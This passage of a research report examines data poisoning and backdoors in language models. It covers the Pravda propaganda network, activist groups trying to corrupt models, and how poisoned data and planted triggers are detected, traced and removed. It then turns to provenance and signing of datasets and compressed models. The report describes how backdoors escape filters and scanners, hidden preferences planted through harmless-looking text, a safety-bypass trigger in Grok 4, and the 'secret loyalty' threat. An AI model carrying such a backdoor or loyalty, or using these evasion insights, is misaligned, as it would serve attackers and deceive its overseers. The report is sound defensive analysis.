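The Pravda network is the most important case for the claim that attackers have moved to data, because it appears to be a state-aligned campaign aimed at AI. It consists of about 150 websites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed to be written more for chatbots than for people. A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

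Accounts of that finding differ on what the network corrupted. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which they look up while answering. Hershkovitz writes that the operation successfully poisons training data, and his evidence includes more than 1,900 links to the network's sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Those links could lead people and crawlers to the sites, but they don't show that any model learned from the sites.

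DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides better evidence. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site. It found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Training on Common Crawl is unlikely to have caused NewsGuard's result in March 2025, because the archive held so few of these pages four months earlier. AI companies may have collected more pages with their own crawlers, or from the network's sites in other languages.

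The second number is large enough to matter for later models. About 5.5% of pages passed the filters that Graf and colleagues tested. At that rate, about 2,200 of the 40,000 would pass, though the filters might treat news articles differently and deduplication would remove many reposted ones. That is well above 250, but comparing the two counts is misleading because the 250 documents all taught one response to a trigger that appeared nowhere else, while Pravda's articles cover many subjects that other training documents also discuss.

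DFRLab couldn't test whether the articles had affected a model. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. It tested older propaganda instead, by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text:

- An article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine came back almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.
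- Articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, did not come back, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- Web pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, did not come back either. Their text loads only when a browser runs a script, so Common Crawl had saved empty pages. But the model did reproduce a press release from Chinese state television that the network had circulated.

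The RT result is good evidence that the model trained on that text. It doesn't show that the model believes the claim or would repeat it when asked an ordinary question. The Doppelgänger result shows that a large presence in Common Crawl may not be enough.

Retrieval probably explains most of what users saw. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, tested four chatbots in April 2025. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 answered narrow questions about details the mainstream press hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects on which a web search finds few reliable sources. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to dispute it.

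Their evidence is stronger against NewsGuard's figure than against poisoning in general. A chatbot that cites a page has usually just looked it up, so counting citations reveals little about training. A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to publish on subjects nobody else covers.

Propaganda can reach training data without anyone aiming it at AI. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media in the FineWeb dataset. State media made up a substantial share of all the data in some languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. State outlets publish a lot, charge nothing and use many languages, so crawlers collect their work. State media could bias a model more than the Pravda network does, but it counts as poisoning only if someone published it to change models.

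### Activists who want to damage models

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, states on its website that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports one unnamed source's claim that the project's members work for large US AI companies. Most of the project's flawed code passed the coding filters that Zhang and colleagues tested, but nobody appears to have shown that the code made a released model worse.

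The Reddit group r/poisonai began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post invented stories, hoping that AI systems will repeat them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that aims to make future models less reliable.

In the group's best-known success, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written answer in June 2026 stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews writes that the language model had absorbed the group's posts, but the dates make training a very unlikely explanation. The posts put his death on 7 June, and Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported the false answer on 25 June. DuckDuckGo uses models already trained by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral,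 and none of them could plausibly have trained a new model on those posts and released it in under three weeks. The search tool must instead have found the posts and summarised them.

DuckDuckGo could correct the answer because a search company can block a source immediately. Reddit has not acted against the group, saying its posts are clearly satire. The posts may still end up in later models' training data, where the joke would be harder to remove.

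### Real attacks on AI hardware

Public evidence of real hardware attacks is at least as scarce. Smith and Ingram list hardware Trojans, side channels and the Hermes attack, which copied entire models by reading the unencrypted traffic between a computer and its graphics card. All their examples come from academic papers. Harrison's remarks about the supply chain imply that silicon providers see some attacks, but he gave no cases. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal or a government using Rowhammer, a side channel or a hardware Trojan against an AI system.

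Hardware attacks could happen without becoming public. Reading a model's weights through a side channel leaves the model working normally. An operator who finds a flipped bit may blame a faulty memory chip, since memory also fails on its own. A company that discovers an attack has little reason to announce it.

Activists such as Poison Fountain and the Reddit group, by contrast, want publicity and recruits, so the public hears about them even if they achieve nothing. Counting known cases would therefore make data attacks look more common than hardware attacks, whatever the true numbers are.

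### The numbers offered as evidence of growth

Several organisations have measured how often chatbots repeat or cite propaganda. Besides the two studies from 2025, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined answers about the Latvian election. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks disinformation online, tested two models on subjects with little mainstream coverage.

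| Study | Who ran or commissioned it | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | A company that tracks misinformation | Do chatbots repeat Pravda's false claims? | Full set of questions not published | 33% of answers |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Academic researchers | Do chatbots support Kremlin-linked claims or cite Pravda? | 416 answers to 13 questions | 5% supported a claim, 8% cited Pravda |
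| GDI, October 2026 | GDI | Do models repeat Kremlin-aligned claims where other coverage is scarce? | 128 answers from each of two models | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | A NATO-accredited research centre | Which sources do AI assistants cite on an election? | 18,263 answers from four assistants | Hostile-state sources in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian |

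The studies that found 5% in 2025 and 70% in 2026 differ too much to show that the problem grew sharply. GDI deliberately chose subjects that lacked reliable coverage, while the earlier study also asked about widely debunked claims. The studies also used different models and languages, and some counted false claims while others counted sources. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase as the election approached and attribute the differences between languages mainly to retrieval. Both 2026 studies therefore concern what assistants look up, and neither measures poisoned training data.

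DFRLab's count of Pravda pages is closer to a measure of growth in data attacks, because DFRLab used the same question and archive at both dates. But the count also partly reflects how quickly Common Crawl archived the site. Pravda had been publishing since 2023, and Common Crawl only began archiving it much faster in November 2024.

If an industry survey asked companies whether they had suffered data poisoning, the answers would be hard to interpret. A security manager may count a prompt injection or a batch of bad data as poisoning, while a company with an undetected backdoor in its model would answer no. Many such surveys also come from firms that sell protection. A useful survey would have to define poisoning narrowly, ask how the company confirmed it and ask the same questions about hardware attacks.

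Incident databases depend largely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they are more likely to include incidents that were visible and embarrassing. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI, mixes case studies of real attacks with case studies of exercises by security researchers. Hershkovitz cites the catalogue's list of methods to support his claim that poisoning shared models and datasets is now among the most realistic ways into national security systems. A method's inclusion on the list shows that experts take it seriously, but not how often attackers use it.

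NIST's count of papers covers all kinds of attacks on machine learning, so it can't show a move towards data even among researchers. Research on hardware attacks is also growing. The first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card appeared in 2025, and at least four more followed in 2026. Judging by those papers alone, attackers would seem to be moving towards hardware.

News coverage tends to treat evidence that poisoning attacks are possible as evidence that they are common. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) calls the rise of poisoning attacks an obstacle to using machine learning and cites the experiment with 250 documents. That experiment measured how few poisoned documents an attack needed in a laboratory, not how often attacks happen.

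### What would count as evidence of a shift

Suppose that *D* data attacks and *H* hardware attacks take place in a year, and that investigators discover a share *d* of the first and *h* of the second. The ratio in the public record is then

known data attacks ÷ known hardware attacks = (*d* · *D*) / (*h* · *H*)

Recorded data attacks can rise relative to hardware attacks even if attackers have changed nothing. If there are 100 attacks of each kind and investigators discover 2% of both, the record contains two of each. If better tools then raise the discovery rate for data attacks to 10%, the record contains ten data attacks and two hardware attacks. More research on poisoning could easily have the same effect, because people find more attacks of the kind they look for.

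To show whether attackers have moved from hardware to data, figures would have to cover the same companies over several years, with equally thorough checks of their hardware and their data. They would also have to allow for the growing number of AI systems. If attacks of both kinds double because twice as many companies run models, attackers have not shifted from one to the other.

To confirm a single case, investigators would have to link planted text to a change in a model. They could first check that the text was in the training data, then question the model with its search tools switched off. If it still repeated the false claim, they could compare it with a similar model trained without the text. For a closed model, normally only the developer can do all of this. Outsiders can do part of it with open models, for instance by comparing versions trained before and after the text appeared.

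Evidence about attackers' decisions would be more direct still. Court records or seized messages might show a group giving up hardware attacks because planting data was cheaper. Prices on criminal markets could also help. Hershkovitz writes that criminals already sell poisoning as a service, but he cites research papers and online commentary. A named seller or an identified victim would be far more convincing. Investigators should also count ordinary break-ins, since attackers could lose interest in hardware without turning to training data.

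## Detecting poison in data and in trained models

A developer who suspects poisoning may have to find a few hundred documents among billions, without knowing the trigger or the behavior the documents are meant to instill. Even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless documents than poisoned ones. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of the poison but also flags 1% of the harmless documents. It will flag about 10 million documents, of which about 248 are poisoned. The developer could discard them all without losing much data, but still wouldn't know whether anyone had attacked.

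Developers can defend a model before, during or after training. According to Li and colleagues, defences used after training generally require access to the model's weights and a small set of clean data. A customer who can only send questions to a model has neither.

### Checking the data before training

The easiest check is to compare each file with a recorded hash, but this can't reveal poison that was in the file before the hash was recorded.

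Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from the rest, so it doesn't need an earlier copy. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) described a method for image classifiers that researchers still use for comparison. The poisoned images in their tests had a small mark and a wrong label, such as a plane with one grey pixel that was labelled as a bird. The method has six steps:

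1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the images with one label and record the features φ(x) that a late layer of the network computes for each.
3. Subtract the average features φ̄ from each image's features.
4. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most.
5. Give each image the outlier score ((φ(x) − φ̄) · *v*)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train a new network on what remains.

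The mark predicts the label very reliably, so the network learns to weight it heavily, and marked images end up far from the others. Suppose the clean images have values around 0 in the direction *v*, with a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned images have values around 10. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the average is 0.5. A typical poisoned image then scores 9.5², or about 90, while very few clean images score above 12.

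Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. For their main results, they added 500 poisoned images to one label, and the network misread about 90% or more of the marked test images. The method left at most seven of the poisoned images in the data, and a network retrained on the remaining data misread marked images about as rarely as one trained on clean data. In one trial with 250 poisoned images, the method missed 57, but the backdoor still stopped working. The defender has to train the network twice and estimate the largest number of poisoned images the data might contain.

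Rare poison is harder to separate. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the two μ are the average features of each group, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the share of poison. At 5%, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, they would have to be about 4,900σ apart. The method may work at smaller distances, but without a guarantee. Pretraining text also has no labels, so a developer can't narrow the search to one class at a time.

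Outlier detection also fails when the poison looks natural. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that resembled the rest of their class. It specified which class to search, where 100 of the 800 images were poisoned, and let the method flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poisoned images.

Natural-looking text causes the same problem. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers to everyday questions. The answers carried a hidden preference for a person, country or religion without openly mentioning it. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, named the planted favourite after the researchers applied different defences to the data. Activation clustering, like spectral signatures, looks for poisoned examples whose features differ from the rest,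 but does so by sorting examples into groups.

| Planted favourite | 10% of examples removed at random | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 72% | 56% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 78% | 64% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 65% | 49% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 36% | 30% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did no better than removing examples at random. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. A language model that knew exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers. Rewriting helped in three of the four cases but didn't remove the preference.

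The test put the outlier methods at a disadvantage, though, because every training example was poisoned and there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. Draganov and colleagues also took the features from a general-purpose text model, whereas the original method takes them from a network that has trained on the poison and learned to emphasise the trigger. The attack also requires much more control over the data than a typical backdoor does. Its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, so a few hundred in a large dataset would probably have little effect.

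*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides a fairer test, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. It evaluates three outlier detectors for text and a language model that judges the quality of each example. Most versions of these methods found no poison. The best one missed more than half of it and had an F1 score of 0.378.

Simple filters catch crude poison. In another test by Draganov and colleagues, a filter for unusually frequent words caught every example containing a strange inserted word. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated all the poisoned text as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to make that text look natural.

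### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A developer can also limit the harm from poison without finding it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) described a way to do this for classifiers. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which assigns the example to one of *k* parts. The developer trains a separate model on each part. The models then vote on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

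The hash depends only on the example itself, so inserting an example changes just one part of the data and therefore at most one vote. Suppose there are 250 models, and 160 of them classify a picture as a stop sign, 60 as a speed limit sign and 30 as something else. The stop sign leads by 100 votes. An inserted example can at best switch one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. An attacker therefore needs 50 examples just to reach a tie at 110 votes each. In general, the answer is safe from about

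(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

inserted examples. The exact number can be one lower, depending on how the developer breaks ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part.

This guarantee holds no matter how natural the poison looks. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

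The method reduces accuracy. The guarantee can never exceed *k*/2 examples, so strong protection requires many models, each trained on little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images could provably withstand.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
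|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples, but it needs more for photographs. The networks that Tran and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 got about 92% of the test images right. There may be little room to improve on partition and vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the method comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's unproven conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

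The method is impractical for a large language model. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. Dividing JoyAI-LLM Flash's 20.7 trillion training tokens among them would leave about 41 billion each, enough for a model with about 2 billion weights by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight. Training 500 small models need not take more compute than training one very large one, but they would be far less capable. All 500 would also have to run for every answer and agree almost unanimously. They would rarely agree when generating ordinary text, because most sentences can continue in many acceptable ways.

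### Scanning a finished model

The simplest way to examine a trained model is to question it. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, such as what they liked best, and had another language model check the replies for anything odd. This second model flagged every test of the models with a planted preference, but also 30% of tests of clean models. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

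In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the trigger itself. Their scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies mainly on two signs of a backdoor.

One sign of a backdoor is that the model leaks its poisoned training examples, which backdoored models tend to memorise especially well. In tests, a backdoored model given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

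The other sign is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them, so the model processes the trigger almost separately from the user's request.

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model and picks out strings that recur in them. It then puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and calculates a score for each piece. In simplified form, the score is

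score = *γA* + *δE* + *ζB*

*A* is the attention from the question to the piece, *E* is the randomness of the model's output, and *B* measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* weight the three terms. A real trigger should make all three low. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring pieces substantially changes the model's answers.

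Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). The other six wrote insecure code after the trigger, and the scanner detected five, although for one of those five the trigger it found looked nothing like the planted one. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

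These are good results, but the test was narrow. All 41 models with the fixed sentence had the same trigger, and 39 of them were versions of five base models. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The poison was also unusually concentrated. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed sentence were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easy to memorise. The researchers did not test models poisoned during pretraining, which might leak much less of the poison if it made up only 250 documents among trillions of tokens.

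The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoors in two models with about 7 billion weights. But an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact triggers, and Souly and colleagues saw such responses become rare in pretraining even without such training.

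The scanner can't examine models whose weights the developer keeps private. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. It may also miss triggers that depend on meaning or context, because there is no fixed string for the model to leak.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the leaking step on a backdoor of that kind, triggered by gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 leaked texts was related to it.

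Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune a public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to set off the backdoor, so the imitation doesn't learn it. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and calculate for each prompt *x*

*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(*h*_imitation, *h*_suspect))

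where each *h* is a list of numbers describing a model's activity at one layer, and the sum runs over all the layers. A high score means that the suspect is processing the prompt in a way that the imitation never learned.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this score. A perfect ranking would get 1. The method got 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with about 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, it got only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. An inspector still has to read the highest-ranked prompts and guess what they have in common. The researchers also made sure the test included some prompts related to the triggers, which a real inspector couldn't do.

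Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the inspector already knows the harmful action and wants to find its trigger, such as a particular year. Their methods recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

### Tracing an output back to its source

If a model has already done something harmful, investigators can try to find the training examples responsible. The curvature formula for poisoning also suggests how to do this. The influence of training example *i* on a harmful output *b* is approximately

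influence = *g*_bᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ / *N*

where *g*_b and *g*ᵢ are the gradients of the loss on the output and on the example, *H* is the curvature of the training loss, and *N* is the number of training examples. A large positive value means that training on the example made the harmful output more likely.

The calculation requires an output to start from. Tran and colleagues point out that such methods don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on ordinary inputs. Tracing is therefore useful only after someone has seen the trigger work. Even then, calculating a gradient for each of several billion documents takes a lot of compute, and *H* is far too large to calculate exactly. In April 2026, Hershkovitz described this kind of forensic work as immature and costly, and listed it among the main gaps in research.

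Once investigators know the trigger, they may be able to find the poison with an ordinary text search. Microsoft's scanner could help, because it sometimes recovers whole poisoned examples. Neither approach is likely to work well against the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, which seem to come from slight biases in thousands of harmless-looking answers.

### Removing a backdoor

A developer who can't identify the poisoned documents can still try to repair the model. Further training on clean data can make a backdoor fade, but not reliably. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, one of these methods, training the model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoor harder to detect.

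Unlearning aims at the backdoor directly. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training for the poisoned examples and adjusts the weights to make the attacker's answer less likely. At the same time, it trains on clean examples so that the model keeps its abilities:

L = L_clean − L_poison

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains why this can leave the trigger working. A classifier might sort news into four topics and label any article containing the trigger as "business". Unlearning lowers the probability of "business", so the combined probability of the other three topics has to rise. L_poison does not favour the correct topic, so the classifier may now label every article containing the trigger as "sports". The attack success rate for "business" falls to zero, and a developer who measures only this will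 think the repair has worked.

Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer to each text with and without the trigger. They report that this reduces such shifts with little harm to ordinary performance. But the developer must first know or reconstruct the trigger.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a possible way around that requirement. They studied six language models with up to 8 billion weights and eight backdoors, which made the models switch language, change their tone, write in capitals or lower case, or repeat a fixed sentence. They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on that backdoor's trigger followed by normal text. This took only 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens.

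Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing any one of the backdoors for German, capitals or lower case also suppressed the one for French. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

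The idea is promising but needs a harder test. The triggers were all strings of three unusual words, and the researchers had planted most of the backdoors themselves in the same way, so the backdoors may have had more in common with one another than with those an attacker would plant. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived when other kinds were removed. Microsoft's scanner is best at finding that type, so the two methods could complement each other.

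Another approach is to switch off the parts of the model that respond to the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke a model's internal activity into separate features and found some that identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. Switching off most of these features rarely stopped the planted behaviour, although some features in the model's main information stream did control it. An inspector may therefore find where a model recognises a trigger without knowing how to disable the backdoor.

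Matsuoka is somewhat more hopeful about removal. He cites experiments with latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activity and train it to behave well anyway. In the models tested, this improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers the developers didn't know.

### How far filtering and retraining help

Defenders also have advantages. An attacker usually has to plant text without knowing which filters the developer uses, and the developer can change them at any time. An imperfect filter can also be enough. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents created a backdoor and 100 did not, so a filter that removed 60% of the poison would have stopped that attack. Attackers who expect this can plant more documents, but that takes more work and makes a repeated pattern easier to notice.

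Developers can also retrain without documents that have come to look suspicious, and they regularly build new models anyway. But the backdoor will return unless they have found the poison or changed their filters enough to remove it. Retraining one of the largest models on suspicion alone would be very expensive.

Fine-tuning is easier to protect than pretraining, because the datasets are often small enough for people to read and repeating the training may take only hours. But a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can't refilter the pretraining data or repeat the pretraining. If that model is already poisoned, the company has to rely on scanning and unlearning, or choose another model.

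## How security practice and rules are changing

A company that downloads a model usually can't tell what data its developer trained it on. Security work on AI has concentrated on protecting chips and preventing theft of model weights. Some researchers and government agencies now also want developers to keep a record, known as provenance, of which data went into a model, where it came from and who changed it. When someone discovers a poisoned dataset, this record shows which models were trained on it, though it doesn't remove the poison.

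### Theft and tampering

Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, argues that a developer can keep its weights perfectly secret and still end up with a compromised model. Theft violates confidentiality but leaves the developer's copy working as intended, while tampering violates integrity. Banerjee notes that the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for preventing weight theft, but that no equivalent exists for integrity.

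KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers, reflects the same priorities. It can already decrypt a confidential model inside protected hardware, but a feature to check that the model is the one the operator approved was still only a proposal when Kliukovkin (2026) described it in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe and wrote the proposal.

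Banerjee considers training data the most important thing to protect because he thinks other kinds of tampering are easier to notice. Crude damage, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, does make a model visibly worse than its last saved checkpoint. But Microsoft planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, and the altered models in HAMLOCK still gave the right answers. A developer would catch such edits by comparing a hash of the model's weights with a hash of the originals rather than by monitoring its performance.

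Banerjee recommends the same check against model swaps, in which an attacker with access to the servers replaces the approved model with a poisoned one. Protecting the training data isn't enough either, because it doesn't prevent a swap.

The two problems also overlap in practice. Access controls that stop employees from copying the weights can stop them from editing the training files, but they don't protect against text that an outsider plants on the public web.

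Banerjee's evidence that such text has already changed a released model is weak. He found no good evidence that the Pravda network had done so. His better example is Grok 4, which was trained on posts from the social network X, including many jailbreaks by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. A short prompt that referred to Pliny was enough to remove the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee called this an accident and wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public code. But *AI Integrity*, a longer report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), states that Pliny did plant text in public code to backdoor another model, DeepSeek R1. Neither account describes a test with the model's search tools switched off or a comparison with a model trained without Pliny's text.

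Banerjee has his own doubts about backdoors. One that responds to a common trigger, such as any American codebase, would probably show up in testing before release. One that responds to an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only the places where that phrase occurs. In the long run, he worries most about a secret loyalty, where a model works for an attacker's interests whenever it gets the chance, without any trigger. That danger assumes that training can reliably give a model such a loyalty and that nobody could easily prove it was there, both of which he finds plausible but uncertain. In a follow-up, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Banerjee wrote that defenders have structural advantages.

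A complete, tamper-proof copy of the training data could help defenders find backdoors. Banerjee suggests running all of it through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. If the poisoned documents contain the trigger, this would reveal both the backdoor and what sets it off. It would take a lot of computation, but not an absurd amount. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token and reading takes two, so one pass would need about a third of the computation of the original training. Having the model write answers would add to that. The method would miss poison that contains no trigger, such as the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*.

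Some experimental evidence supports keeping training data available to auditors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a test in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had access to the weights and the training data. The team that could only send questions to the model failed, and most outside auditors work under that restriction.

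### One dataset from publisher to training run

The main tool for provenance is the digital signature. The publisher computes a hash of each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list, then recompute the hashes to see whether any file has changed. *Sentry* (2025) describes how developers are extending this method from ordinary software to datasets and models.

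Suppose a publisher collects 50,000 programming questions and answers from volunteers, and one volunteer has slipped in 250 poisoned examples.

1. **Publication.** The publisher signs the collection and uploads it to a hub. The signature covers the poisoned examples along with everything else.
2. **Download.** A developer checks the files against the signed list. If an intruder has changed a file on the hub, the hashes don't match and the developer rejects it. The volunteer's examples pass, because nobody has changed them since the publisher signed.
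3. **Curation.** The developer removes duplicates and reformats the text, so the original hashes no longer match. Someone has to sign the new version and record what they did. A dishonest employee could add poison at this step and sign the result, but the record would show whose key signed it.
4. **Training.** The training program checks the stored data once more before it starts. This catches an intruder who altered the files after curation.
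5. **Release.** The developer signs the finished checkpoint together with the hash of the dataset. Buyers now know what the developer says it trained on, but the signature alone doesn't prove that this dataset produced these weights.

The 250 examples passed every check and entered the model because a signature proves only that the data hasn't changed since someone signed it. It can't show whether the data was already poisoned. Once somebody notices the poison, the developer can use the records to trace it to the volunteer, find every model that trained on it and retrain from a clean version.

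The last step, tying proof about the training data to the finished model, is the weakest. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), developers lack an efficient way to do this cryptographically.

### When the signed model is not the one people run

A signature also protects only the files it covers. A released model comes with templates and configuration files that affect how it behaves, and people often change these after the weights are signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses these unsigned files. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but developers on open hubs rarely do this.

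Many people who run open models on their own computers use a compressed version, with the weights rounded to about four bits each. The person who compresses the model is usually not the developer who signed the original. That person could sign the compressed version too, but the signature would show only where the file came from, since a dishonest person can also sign a backdoored file.

A user could settle the matter by repeating the rounding and comparing the files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often the published information makes this possible:

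verifiability rate = files that an outsider can reproduce exactly ÷ files examined

In a sample of 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026, none recorded the compiler, processor type and numerical settings, all of which can change the result of compression. The usual file format has no field for these details, so their absence reflects the format as much as the people who use it. By comparison, an outsider can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files.

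The gap looks fixable. In a trial on four repositories that disclosed their main inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the most common four-bit format from the published information alone. After adding two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five on another. They also found a compiler setting that produced the same output on every platform they tested and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%.

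Exact copies matter because if legitimate rounding can produce slightly different files, a small malicious edit can pass as ordinary variation. Liu and Tsai tried a statistical test, but it missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the rounding, since a backdoor in the original weights passes through rounding unchanged.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a model consists of, including its datasets, the model it started from, its licence and its known limitations. The idea comes from ordinary software, where such lists help companies find every product that contains a faulty component.

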